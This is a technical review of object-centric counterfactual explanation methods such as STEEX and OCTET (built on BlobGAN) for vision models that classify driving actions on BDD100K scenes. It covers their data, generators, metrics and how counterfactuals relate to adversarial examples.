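# Object-centric counterfactual explanations for vision models trained on driving scenes

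## Counterfactual explanations and why crowded driving scenes are hard to explain

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier's output is a slightly changed version of the input image for which the classifier gives a different output. For example, a network might receive a photograph from a car's front camera and output "Stop". The photograph shows a red traffic light, a car ahead with its brake lights on, and a short stretch of road between that car and the camera. The output could depend on any of these, on two of them together, or on something no driver would consider, such as the colour of a shopfront. To find out, a person can edit the photograph and run the network again. If the output stays "Stop" when the light is changed to green, but switches when the car ahead is moved ten metres further away, then for this photograph the output depended on the car's distance but not on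 the colour of the light.

Counterfactual methods automate this editing. The search changes only the image, while the weights of the network under study, called the decision model, stay fixed. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022), one of the two central methods for street scenes, requires the change to be both minimal and meaningful. Superfluous changes mislead viewers, who cannot tell which ones affected the decision, and viewers learn nothing from changes they cannot see or name. The idea of counterfactual explanations comes from decisions about tabular data. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) repeats the standard example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. In it, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000.

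For images the task becomes an optimisation problem. Write $M$ for the decision model, $x^q$ for the original photograph (the query image) and $y$ for the output that the altered image should produce. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, the other central method, start from this objective:

$$\arg\min_{x}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(x),\, y) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(x^{q},\, x)$$

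The first term, the decision loss, measures how far the model's output is from $y$. For a classifier, it can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target class. The second term, the distance loss, penalises differences from the query image. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the distance loss relative to the decision loss. A high value keeps the new image close to the query image but may leave the decision unchanged, while a low value allows larger edits to change the decision. If $M$ is differentiable, the search can start at the query image and use gradient descent. It may not find the closest possible counterfactual, since the objective for a deep network has many local minima.

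Driving research also uses the word "counterfactual" for a different task, predicting what the camera would have recorded if the car had braked or accelerated instead. The predictions come from a world model, a network that generates future video from past video and a chosen manoeuvre. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that such predictions fall short of true counterfactuals when they ignore what actually happened next. Whether or not they meet that standard, these predictions concern events on the road, whereas a counterfactual explanation concerns a model's output on a still image.

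Saliency maps are the more common way to explain a vision model. They mark the pixels or regions that most influence the output. For the scene above, the map might highlight the traffic light. Jacob and colleagues object that this leaves out the decisive fact that the light was red. Zemni and colleagues similarly object that highlighting a pedestrian doesn't show whether it mattered that the person faced toward or away from the car. They also cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence that some saliency maps can be independent of the model and act as edge detectors. A counterfactual is easier to check, because anyone can feed it to the decision model and see whether the output changes. However, counterfactuals have their own weakness, which comes directly from the objective.

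### The same objective produces adversarial examples

Suppose the search runs over pixels. A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels, the size that both STEEX and OCTET use for driving scenes, consists of 393,216 numbers. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the model's score for the target class changes with the $i$-th number. Shifting every number by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the favourable direction raises the score by roughly

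$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|,$$

a sum of nearly four hundred thousand contributions. No single shift is visible, yet together they can carry the image across the decision boundary. The result is an adversarial example, a picture that looks identical to the query and that the model puts in another class. It satisfies "minimal" almost perfectly. The viewer sees the same red light, the same brake lights and the same gap, now with the output "Move Forward".

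Researchers disagree about why networks have this weakness, and the linear sum above reflects only one account. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, attributes it more to how little of the input space the training images cover. The nearest image across a decision boundary will probably lie in a region without training data, where the network's output is unreliable.

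The usual remedy is to stop searching over pixels. A generator $G$ is a trained network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into a realistic image. If $z^q$ is the code whose image best matches the query, the objective becomes

$$\arg\min_{z}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(G(z)),\, y) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(z^{q},\, z).$$

Every candidate is now an output of $G$. A good generator seldom produces high-frequency adversarial noise, so the search has to change the decision in other ways, such as repainting a light or altering a lane marking.

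Browne and Swift give reason to doubt that this separates explanations from attacks. They write both tasks as one problem, finding the input closest to $x$ that the model puts in a different class, and conclude that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. Wachter and colleagues had noticed the resemblance and proposed two differences, both of which Browne and Swift reject. The first was that work on adversarial examples uses the wrong distance, one that spreads the change thinly over many input features. But attacks that alter a single pixel make a visible change that is as sparse as possible, and they still explain nothing. The second was that adversarial images fall outside the space of real images and so describe no possible world. Browne and Swift respond with adversarial images that still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

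A generator in effect implements the second answer, that realism separates explanations from attacks, so the same objection applies to it. If realism does not separate them, forcing every candidate to look realistic cannot be enough. OCTET provides some evidence for this. When Zemni and colleagues reconstructed query images with their generator, before searching for any counterfactual, the decision model kept its decision on 91.3% of them. On the rest, the decision changed because of differences that nobody had chosen and that pointed to no particular object.

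But the generator also changes which variables the search operates on, and by Browne and Swift's own account this can help. They hold that a counterfactual explains when the altered quantities mean something to the person receiving the explanation, as income does but the redness of one pixel does not. A latent code with one number for the horizontal position of a car would meet this condition, but a code in which every number shifts the whole picture a little would not, however lifelike the pictures. The equivalence therefore still holds mathematically, but to produce explanations the generator needs a latent code organised in terms that people use for streets.

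Others have tried to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples in different ways. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) separates them by aim, since an attacker wants a change nobody notices and an explainer wants a short list of changes that make sense. Freiesleben replies that a definition should not depend on anyone's intentions, and proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified while a counterfactual need not be. He argues that the two must differ because a classifier that is right about every image that has a true label would have no adversarial examples but would still have counterfactuals. For any 3, there is some nearest image that it correctly calls a 9.

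That refutes strict identity, but an image that is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition can still be informative. Suppose the smallest edit that turns "Move Forward" into "Stop" is to paint a roadside billboard red. The road is still clear, so the new output is wrong and the image is adversarial. Yet few facts about the model would be more useful to an engineer than its response to this edit. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) gave theoretical support for the resemblance. They identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

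Using a generator can also hide part of what a model relies on. In one of the accounts of adversarial examples that Freiesleben surveys, Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks exploit patterns that are truly predictive in the training data but that humans do not use. If they are right, an adversarial example accurately reflects what the decision depended on, but humans cannot interpret it. A search limited to a generator's outputs will miss such patterns, so it can reveal that a model depends on brake lights but not that it relied on nothing else.

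### Why a street is harder than a face

Most early work on image counterfactuals explained classifiers of face portraits, for example by showing what makes a face count as young or smiling. A portrait has one object, in the centre and at a predictable size, whereas a street scene has dozens that can vary independently, and the one that matters to the model's decision may be a traffic light a few pixels wide. If the generator blurs that light, the search for a counterfactual cannot show its effect. This is part of why the portrait methods did not transfer to street scenes and why STEEX took a different approach.

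Many different changes to a driving scene could also be enough to alter a classifier's decision. Jacob and colleagues list changes to the colour of the lights, the road markings and the visibility, as well as a new pedestrian or an obstacle where a car used to be. They add that even a complete list would be of little use, since the user would have to work out which entries matter. A search normally returns one image, showing a change that was sufficient in that scene, though other changes may have been sufficient too.

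The direction in which the decision changes also matters. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) expresses the traffic rules for such scenes in logic, where a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle each implies "stop". If a decision model followed rules like these, adding one hazard to a clear road would change its decision to "Stop", but reversing a "Stop" decision would require removing every hazard. In the scene at the start, a counterfactual that only turns the light green would fail if the close car were also sufficient for "Stop". A trained network may not follow these rules, which is the reason for examining it.

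Position is the third difficulty, and perhaps the most serious for methods first developed for portraits. A car parked at the kerb calls for different driving than the same car two metres further left, even though it looks the same. In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how much the wider scene helps a network predict which actions are open to the driver. They used F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The network scored 0.605 with features from the detected objects alone, 0.704 with features of the whole scene alone, and 0.734 with both. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score for objects alone to missing spatial information. Zemni and colleagues also found that position matters. For "Stop" and "Move Forward", their counterfactuals highlight the distance of the car in front when objects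 may move, and its brake lights when only appearance may change, so a method that cannot move objects would have missed the effect of distance.

### The driving data and the decision model

Both central methods use the BDD100K dataset, which Yu, Chen and colleagues introduced in *BDD100K* (2018). It holds 100,000 videos, each 40 seconds long, from drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. The frame at the tenth second of each video is annotated for image tasks, and 10,000 images have a class label on every pixel. Day and night are about equally common. That variety is itself a difficulty. An object detector that Yu and colleagues trained on 30,000 daytime images scored 30.6 in average precision on daytime images and 23.6 on images from other times.

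The labels for driving decisions come from BDD-OIA, an extension of BDD100K by Xu and colleagues. They selected clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, and had crowd workers annotate 22,924 of them, each five seconds long. An average BDD-OIA image contains 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles, compared with 1.2 and 9.7 in BDD100K as a whole. Only a few of the pedestrians and vehicles in a BDD-OIA image affect what the driver should do. Each clip has four yes-or-no action labels: move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, and turn right. Lane changes count as turns.

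A "yes" means only that the action is possible, not that the driver took it or should have. "Stop" and "Move Forward" can therefore both hold, as on an empty road where a car may either drive on or pull up. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) also reads the labels this way, but the benchmark suite with the traffic rules adds a rule that "stop" excludes "forward". Xu and colleagues' counts suggest that the annotators mostly treated the two labels as mutually exclusive. There are 12,491 "forward" labels and 10,432 "stop" labels, 22,923 in all, which is one fewer than the number of clips. Clips with neither label therefore outnumber clips with both by exactly one. Scenes in which a car can neither proceed nor stop must be rare, so clips with both labels must be rare too. A network trained on these labels has probably learned the two as near opposites, and a counterfactual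 for one will tend to look like a counterfactual against the other.

BDD-OIA also has 21 labels for the reasons behind the actions, such as "traffic light is green". These don't replace counterfactuals, because they record what a human annotator thought relevant, and a network trained on the actions may use something else. The labels are also imperfect. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" with no traffic light in view. This may be partly because the annotators labelled clips while the networks receive only the final frame, and a light can leave the picture in five seconds. Networks also predict the reasons poorly. Xu and colleagues' best overall F1 for them was 0.422, and in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), where models had labelled reasons for only 126 images, the best score was 0.16.

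The decision model in OCTET's experiments is a DenseNet121, a standard convolutional network for image classification, with one yes-or-no output for each of the four actions. STEEX had used the same network for "Move Forward" alone. The turn labels deserve some caution because a comparable whole-image network, a ResNet-101 that Xu and colleagues trained as a baseline, scored 0.755 on "forward" but only 0.098 on "left" and 0.108 on "right". The DenseNet121 may do better, but if it also predicts turns poorly, counterfactuals for its turn decisions may show features that have little to do with turning.

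### Three measures of a counterfactual

The success rate, called the flip rate in some papers, is the share of counterfactuals that the decision model puts in the target class.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures realism over a whole set of images. A pretrained network called Inception converts every image to a list of features, and the FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features between the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

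$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. Since the FID describes sets, it cannot say whether one particular counterfactual looks real.

LPIPS compares two individual images, here a counterfactual and its query. It also uses the features of a pretrained network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity, and a lower value means the images look more alike. Zemni and colleagues observe that it weights structural changes disproportionately, so a method that moves a car scores worse than one that recolours it, even when the move is the simpler explanation.

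None of the three metrics measures whether a change is meaningful. Adversarial examples made by imperceptibly changing the query's pixels would nearly always succeed, closely resemble the query and barely affect the realism of the set. They would probably score better on all three than any counterfactuals that make meaningful changes.

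## Changing appearance while the scene layout stays fixed

STEEX splits a street photograph into a semantic layout and a description of how each class of thing looks. The layout assigns every pixel a class, such as road, car or traffic light. STEEX keeps the layout fixed and searches only over the description, so a counterfactual can turn a light green or switch off a car's brake lights, but every object keeps its place and outline. Jacob and colleagues accepted this restriction because it narrows the long list of edits that could change a driving decision. It also let them use generators that produce images from a layout, which already worked well on scenes with many objects.

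### From photograph to counterfactual

The procedure first runs the decision model on the query image to choose the target output. If the model's score for "Move Forward" is above 0.5, the target is "Stop". Otherwise, the target is "Move Forward". A segmentation network, DeepLabV3, then infers the semantic layout using 20 classes. Jacob and colleagues trained it on 10,000 BDD100k images with annotated layouts, so users don't need to label new photographs.

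Next, an encoder describes the appearance of each class. It follows a design that Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2019), in *SEAN*, proposed for editing images region by region. The encoder computes 512 features at every location and averages them over all the locations of one class. If $R_c$ is the set of locations that belong to class $c$ and $f(p)$ is the list of features at location $p$, the style vector of the class is

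$$z_c = \frac{1}{|R_c|} \sum_{p \in R_c} f(p).$$

A class that does not appear in the photograph gets a vector of zeros. The averaging discards shape and position because Zhu and colleagues hold that a region's style should not depend on its outline. With 20 classes, the latent code has 10,240 numbers, all describing appearance.

The generator, also from SEAN, redraws the picture from the layout and the style vectors. It copies each vector to all the pixels of its class, and small convolutional networks turn the resulting map into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for every pixel and feature channel. At each of many layers, the generator takes the activation $h$ and replaces it with

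$$\gamma(z, S)\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta(z, S),$$

where $S$ is the layout, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel. Both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weighted sums of a term computed from the style vectors and a term computed from the layout alone. At a pixel labelled "traffic light", the traffic-light vector thus governs the look, while the layout determines that there is a traffic light there at all.

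The encoder and generator are trained together to reconstruct images from their layouts and style vectors. Inversion, the task of finding a latent code that reproduces the query image, therefore takes only one pass through the encoder, which outputs the code $z^q$.

From there the search minimises

$$\arg\min_{z}\; -\log p_M\big(y \mid G(S^q, z)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{N} \lVert z^q_c - z_c \rVert_2^2,$$

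where $p_M$ is the probability that the decision model assigns to the target class $y$, $S^q$ is the layout of the query image and $N$ is the number of classes. The distance loss is the squared L2 distance between the old and new style vectors, summed over the classes. At each step the generator draws an image from the current vectors, the decision model evaluates it, and Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number, updates the vectors. Jacob and colleagues ran 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.3$. The weights of all the networks stay frozen.

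They chose the highest $\lambda$ that kept the success rate on the training images above 99.5%, which was 0.3 for all five classifiers, one for driving and four for faces. The success rate in the evaluation was also above 99.5% for every classifier, but this is less impressive than it looks because the method's settings were chosen to achieve it. If aiming for a high success rate made the explanations worse, the effect would appear in their realism and their closeness to the query.

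The squared distance has a consequence for how the results look. At a minimum of the objective the gradient is zero, so for every class

$$z_c - z^q_c = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\, \nabla_{z_c} L_{\text{decision}}.$$

If small changes to a class's style vector affect the decision loss, the search shifts that vector a little, and the objective doesn't favor changing one class over changing several. Jacob and colleagues describe their counterfactuals as sparse, and many look sparse, but an unrestricted search often alters two or three things at once.

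### Why two earlier methods failed on streets

Jacob and colleagues compared STEEX with two earlier methods, Progressive Exaggeration and DiVE. Researchers had already used both to explain classifiers of face portraits, and had also used Progressive Exaggeration to explain classifiers of medical images. The table gives the FID of each method's counterfactuals as of 2022.

| Classifier and images | STEEX | Progressive Exaggeration | DiVE |
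|---|---|---|---|
| "Move Forward", BDD100k at 512×256 | 58.8 | 141.6 | did not converge |
| Smile, portraits at 256×256 | 21.9 | 52.4 | 107.0 |
| Youth, portraits at 256×256 | 26.8 | 60.7 | 107.5 |
| Smile, portraits at 128×128 | 10.2 | 35.8 | 29.4 |
| Youth, portraits at 128×128 | 11.8 | 53.4 | 33.8 |

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) trains a new generator for every classifier it explains. The method divides the classifier's output range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. The generator receives an encoded photograph and a bin number, and training penalises it when the classifier's output on the new image falls outside that bin. A user can then raise the bin number step by step and watch a face begin to smile. The bin number rescales whole feature channels in the generator, with the same factor at every position in the image. This works for a portrait,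 but in a street scene the generator can hardly alter one small traffic light while leaving everything else alone. When Jacob and colleagues applied the method to driving scenes, the images were blurred and had lost important details of the query image.

DiVE failed for a different reason, which is that it could not reconstruct driving scenes. The method, introduced in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021), uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code, here 128 numbers, and rebuild the image from it. Training encourages each number to control a separate factor of variation. This code is large enough for small portraits, but for a driving scene it would have to record the position and look of every object. When Jacob and colleagues trained DiVE on BDD100k, all its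 reconstructions came out almost uniformly grey, so a search over the codes had no usable images to work with.

The decline was already visible on larger portraits. At 256 by 256 pixels, a face-recognition network matched only 45.9% of DiVE's reconstructions to the person in the original photograph. These reconstructions were made before any search for a counterfactual, which suggests that the autoencoder was the bottleneck.

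The comparison is slightly uneven because STEEX's networks learned from 10,000 annotated layouts, while the other two methods use none. Jacob and colleagues also retrained both rival methods themselves, using the official code. Still, STEEX's advantage of more than 80 FID points over Progressive Exaggeration is hard to explain by tuning, and the published examples are consistent with it.

STEEX's shortfall on driving scenes also comes mostly from the generator. Its reconstructions of the query images, made without changing the style vectors, had an FID of 56.3, against 58.8 for the finished counterfactuals. Zemni and colleagues later inspected STEEX's reconstructions and found that lane lines and brake lights were sometimes missing, which is a problem because driving explanations tend to be about these details. A viewer who compares the counterfactual with the original photograph may think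 the search switched off a brake light that the generator failed to reproduce, so it is safer to compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction.

### Letting only some classes change

Because each class has its own style vector, a user can name the classes that may change, and the search updates only those vectors. Jacob and colleagues call the result a region-targeted counterfactual. In their released code, the user lists the classes, for example road, car and motorcycle.

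Jacob and colleagues restricted the search because unrestricted counterfactuals can be ambiguous. In one photograph, there is a red light and a stopped car ahead, and the decision model outputs "Stop". The unrestricted search turned the light green and also switched off the car's brake lights, so the resulting image doesn't show whether the model needed both changes. When only the traffic-light vector could change, the output still switched to "Move Forward", so the stopped car blocking the way was not enough to keep the model at "Stop" in this photograph. They point out that such a counterfactual can reveal a safety-critical fault.

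When Jacob and colleagues restricted the search to buildings, green gleams on the facades switched the model's output to "Move Forward", and red gleams switched it to "Stop". The model may be responding to patches of red or green light without much regard for what is glowing. Jacob and colleagues conclude only that the model may need further investigation before deployment.

The facades differ from the traffic light in the way that Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish non-trivial explanations from trivial ones. They call an explanation trivial if it changes only the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect, as when adding a smile changes the output of a smile classifier. DiVE avoids such explanations by estimating which latent numbers influence the classifier most and holding those fixed, so the search has to change others. A user who permits changes only to buildings imposes a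 similar restriction by hand. But a search limited to buildings will change them even if the model seldom relies on them. The gleams therefore show that the look of a facade can change the output, but not that any facade contributed to the decision on the unaltered photograph.

These selected examples do not support any claim about rates. The paper's driving figure shows eight region-targeted counterfactuals, with one photograph per direction of the decision for each of four classes (traffic light, car, road and building). Jacob and colleagues write that changing the traffic lights or brake lights "often" switches the decision, but they give no count for any class. Their results do not show how frequently the model would output "Move Forward" behind a stopped car once the light is green.

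Some of the unrestricted examples are also easy to over-read. In one, the brake lights of the car ahead faded more than those of a car to the side. Both cars share one style vector, so the search could not directly treat them differently. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to rely mainly on the vehicle in front, but the difference could equally come from how the generator draws that vector at different places and sizes.

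### Controlled tests on face classifiers

To test whether the explanations reflect the decision model, one needs to know in advance what the model relies on. Jacob and colleagues therefore trained three classifiers to predict whether a person in a portrait is young, each on images that were blacked out except for one region. The visible region was the top 65 of 256 pixel rows for the first classifier, a central rectangle of 110 by 60 pixels for the second, and the bottom 56 rows for the third. Their accuracies were 83%, 87% and 86%, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on complete portraits.

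They then generated counterfactuals for complete portraits and measured the average distance each class's style vector moved over the validation images. Because the vectors of different classes have different scales, they expressed each movement relative to the average for that class across the models. For the classifier trained on the top of the image, the vectors for the hat, hair and background moved most, and those for the necklace, eyes and lips moved least. The vectors that moved most were those for the nose, glasses and eyes in the classifier trained on the middle, and those for the neck, necklace and clothing in the one trained on the bottom.

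These results all match the information available to each classifier. The generator was the same each time, so the differences between the explanations must come from the decision models. This is the best evidence that STEEX's counterfactuals track the model under study, but the test is fairly easy. Hair is nearly always at the top of a portrait, so a classifier limited to the top has to rely on hair or something close to it. The measure can rank models by how much they depend on a given class, but it can't rank the classes within one model, which is what a user would usually want. Jacob and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on street scenes, for example with a driving classifier trained on images without traffic lights.

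Jacob and colleagues also used portraits to check how much the distance loss contributes. Without it ($\lambda = 0$), the share of counterfactuals in which a face-recognition network still recognised the original person fell from 97.6% to 65.2% for the smile classifier and from 96.0% to 37.0% for the youth classifier. The images also became less realistic, with FID rising from 21.9 to 29.7 for smile and from 26.8 to 45.7 for youth. They note that such images can still be informative because they exaggerate the features the classifier responds to, but the images are no longer minimal changes to the query.

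A second ablation replaced the inferred layouts with the annotated ones. The FID improved only slightly, to 21.2 and 25.7, so DeepLabV3's mistakes made little difference on portraits. They may matter more on street scenes. If the segmentation network labels a traffic light a few pixels wide as building, the traffic-light vector has no pixels to act on, and a search restricted to traffic lights cannot change that light.

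### What a fixed layout rules out

No object can move, appear or vanish in a STEEX counterfactual. A red light can fade until no lamp is lit, but its housing stays in place, and the gap to the car ahead can't grow. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and leave shifting, adding and removing objects to future work. The restriction is easy to overlook because the search still succeeds nearly every time. Even when the distance to the car ahead matters most, STEEX will return some change of appearance that is also enough to change the model's decision, so the success rate doesn't show that the search couldn't alter the more important factor. Zemni and colleagues designed OCTET to lift this restriction and later compared the two methods directly.

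All instances of a class in an image also share one style vector, so a user cannot ask what would happen if only the car ahead were braking. If one traffic light is red and another, for a different lane, is green, the encoder averages the two before the search begins. Zhu and colleagues describe a variant of SEAN with a separate vector for each instance, but it needs training data that distinguish individual cars, and STEEX does not use it. The user also cannot select only the brake lights, because they belong to the class "car", along with the paint and the windows.

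Finally, training the generator requires annotated layouts. Zemni and colleagues count this as one of STEEX's two main limitations, since such annotations are expensive and often unavailable. However, the requirement falls on whoever trains the networks, and they can use a segmentation network to label the images. For CelebA, a face dataset without annotated layouts, Jacob and colleagues used a DeepLabV3 trained on a different set of portraits. Some dataset of similar images must still have labels, and its classes determine which parts of a scene a user can ask about.

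## Turning a photograph into a set of editable objects

OCTET lets the search move objects as well as change their appearance. It describes a street as 40 ellipses, called blobs. Each blob has a position, a size, a shape and a list of numbers for its appearance, and a generator turns the blobs into a realistic picture. Moving a car then means changing two coordinates. The generator is adapted from BlobGAN, which Epstein, Park and colleagues (2022) developed for pictures of bedrooms, conference rooms, kitchens and other interiors.

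### From random numbers to a picture

BlobGAN starts with 512 random numbers, which an eight-layer layout network converts into the parameters of $K$ blobs. Blob $k$ has five spatial parameters: the two coordinates of its centre $u_k$, its scale $s_k$, its aspect ratio $a_k$ and its rotation $\theta_k$. The remaining parameters describe what the blob contains. Epstein and colleagues use two vectors for these, one for structure and one for style. Zemni and colleagues write them as a single style vector $\psi_k$, and the rendering formulas are the same for both.

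The next step draws the blobs on a canvas, a grid that holds a list of features at every location instead of a colour. For a location $u$, it first computes a squared distance to the centre of the blob, stretched and rotated to fit the ellipse:

$$d_k(u) = (u-u_k)^{\top}\,(R_k \Sigma_k R_k^{\top})^{-1}\,(u-u_k), \qquad \Sigma_k = c\begin{bmatrix} a_k & 0\\ 0 & 1/a_k\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $R_k$ is the rotation by $\theta_k$, and $c = 0.02$ sets how sharp the edges are. Coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the picture. The opacity of the blob at $u$ is

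$$o_k(u) = \sigma\big(s_k - d_k(u)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A round blob with scale 2, for example, has an opacity of 0.88 at its centre. The opacity falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.2, a fifth of the picture's side, and to 0.08 at a distance of 0.3.

Blobs can overlap, and the order of their indices decides which one is in front. The weight of blob $k$ at a location is its own opacity multiplied by the transparency of every blob with a higher index:

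$$\alpha_k(u) = o_k(u)\prod_{j=k+1}^{K}\big(1-o_j(u)\big)$$

The background has its own vector $\psi_0$ and an opacity of 1 everywhere, so the weights at each location add up to 1. The canvas holds the weighted average $\sum_{k=0}^{K}\alpha_k(u)\,\psi_k$. If a car blob with opacity 0.9 lies in front of a road blob with opacity 0.8, the features at that location are 90% car, 8% road and 2% background. A search over the adjustable parameters can slide one car across another but cannot change which is in front, because the blobs' indices fix their order.

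Finally, a convolutional decoder based on StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, turns the canvas into a picture. Its input is a 16 by 16 grid of structure features. The style features rescale its activations location by location at finer and finer resolutions, much as the style vectors do in STEEX. The ellipse fixes only roughly where something is and how much room it takes up, and the decoder supplies the outline and details such as wheels and windows.

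Changing an object's scale is enough to remove it. At a scale of −5, the blob's opacity is below 0.01 even at its centre, so whatever lies behind it shows through. Because the scale is continuous, gradient descent can remove or insert an object with the same kind of step that it uses to enlarge one. Zemni and colleagues write that OCTET treats an object as absent whenever its scale is zero or negative and leaves the blob off the canvas. By the original formula, however, a blob with a scale of exactly zero still has an opacity of 0.5 at its centre, and Epstein and colleagues refer to a large negative value for removing an object. Either OCTET adds a cut-off or Zemni and colleagues simplified their description.

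The formulas also make small blobs faint, because scale controls both a blob's size and its peak opacity. A round blob that falls to half opacity at a tenth of the picture's side from its centre has a scale of 0.5. Its opacity reaches only 0.62 at the centre, so 38% of the features there come from whatever is behind it. Larger numbers in the style vector can't compensate, because BlobGAN rescales every vector to length 1. The decoder can learn to interpret faint mixtures, but Epstein and colleagues report, without explaining why, that their trained networks struggle to separate small objects, such as lamps on desks, from their surroundings. In a driving scene, a distant traffic light is also small, yet it can matter more to the driving model's decision than anything else in the picture.

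### Why blobs come to stand for objects

BlobGAN trains on photographs without labels, and its training objective has no term for specific kinds of object, such as beds or cars. As in other generative adversarial networks (GANs), a second network called the discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from photographs, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as photographs.

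Objects emerge because of how the canvas constrains the generator. All locations inside a blob receive the same vector, so a blob is best suited to a region whose parts belong together. Convolutions act locally, so the picture's layout has to follow the layout of the blobs. Epstein and colleagues also jitter the blobs at random during training, by up to 0.04 in position (about 10 pixels in a 256-pixel picture), 0.1 radians in rotation and 0.5 in scale. If the generator built one bed from several precisely fitted blobs, the jitter would pull the bed apart. The jitter seems to help only a little, since a bedroom model trained without it produced pictures of comparable quality and was only slightly worse for editing.

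Other ideas made the results worse. Dropping random blobs during training was meant to make them independent, but some objects are always present in some scenes, as refrigerators are in kitchens. The network therefore spread objects over several blobs, which made the objects harder to control. Doubling the number of blobs for bedrooms from 10 to 20 also made the blobs less interpretable.

Epstein and colleagues tested what the blobs had learned by switching them off and using a segmentation network to see which classes of object disappeared. Each blob mostly affected just a few classes. Switching off the blob for beds produced bedrooms without beds, although the training data contain hardly any such rooms. In a model trained on kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms together, one blob drew tables in all three, and its vectors determined whether the table was a coffee table or a kitchen island.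 Zemni and colleagues found similar specialisation in street scenes, where some blobs mainly produce cars and others mainly produce road.

Some of these blobs don't correspond to single objects, though. In the kitchen model, one blob represents the chairs around a table. Each blob also usually appears in a particular region of the picture, and Epstein and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from the data or from the design. A driving counterfactual that moves a car far outside its blob's usual region therefore requires the decoder to draw something it has rarely drawn.

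Blobs also depend on each other, even though each has its own parameters. Epstein and colleagues took the bed from one generated picture and put it in another room. When they chose the room at random, the edited pictures had an FID of 10.88. When they first used the layout network to find a room that suited the bed, the FID was 7.12. The mismatched pictures contained inserted, missing or disfigured objects. OCTET edits the blobs directly, without the layout network, so nothing in its generator ensures that a relocated car still fits the rest of the street. The distance loss limits this problem by keeping the edits small.

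### From bedrooms to streets

Zemni and colleagues trained their own BlobGAN on the training images of BDD100K. Streets contain more objects than bedrooms, so they raised the number of blobs from 10 to 40. More blobs require a larger layout network, because it outputs every parameter of every blob. They compensated by shortening each blob's structure and style vectors, which had 768 and 512 numbers in the bedroom model and have 256 each in OCTET. Epstein and colleagues had made the same cut for their 45-blob model of kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms. Zemni and colleagues also started the decoder from an 8-by-16 grid and added one more upsampling block to produce images of 512 by 256 pixels.

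With these settings, a full description of a street, including the background, has 21,192 numbers, of which only 200 are spatial parameters. STEEX describes a street with 10,240 numbers, none of which concern position.

OCTET's generator was trained for 17 days on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training took 1.5 million steps of 10 images each, or 15 million images counting repeats. Epstein and colleagues trained their models of conference rooms and mixed interiors for the same number of steps, but with 192 images per step on eight A100s. OCTET's generator therefore learned a harder kind of scene from about a nineteenth as many images, and longer training might well improve it.

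Forty blobs are still few for a busy street. Zemni and colleagues identify six that very probably generate cars, while an average BDD100K image contains 9.7 vehicles. Even if a few more blobs sometimes generate cars, some vehicles must share a blob or belong to the background, so a search can't move them individually.

### Finding the blobs of a given photograph

All of this applies to generated images. To explain a decision about a real photograph, OCTET must first find the blobs that reproduce it, and a GAN has no built-in way to do this. STEEX needed only one pass through its encoder, but OCTET uses an encoder to make a quick estimate and then refines it by optimisation for each photograph.

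Zemni and colleagues use an encoder that outputs $h$, the 1,024 numbers that the last layer of the layout network takes as input. That layer, already trained, converts $h$ into blobs. This avoids the very large final layer that the encoder would need to output 21,192 numbers directly.

The encoder trains in two stages of 150,000 steps each. The first uses only generated pictures, because their codes are known exactly. The layout network produces an $h$ from random numbers, the generator draws the picture, and the encoder $E$ learns to recover the code by minimising $L_2(h, E(G(h)))$, where $L_2$ stands for a squared-error loss. The second stage adds real photographs $x$, which have no known codes, so the loss compares pictures as well:

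$$L_2\big(x, G(E(x))\big) + L_{\text{LPIPS}}\big(x, G(E(x))\big) + 0.1\,L_2\big(h, E(G(h))\big) + 0.05\,L_2\big(f_M(x), f_M(G(E(x)))\big)$$

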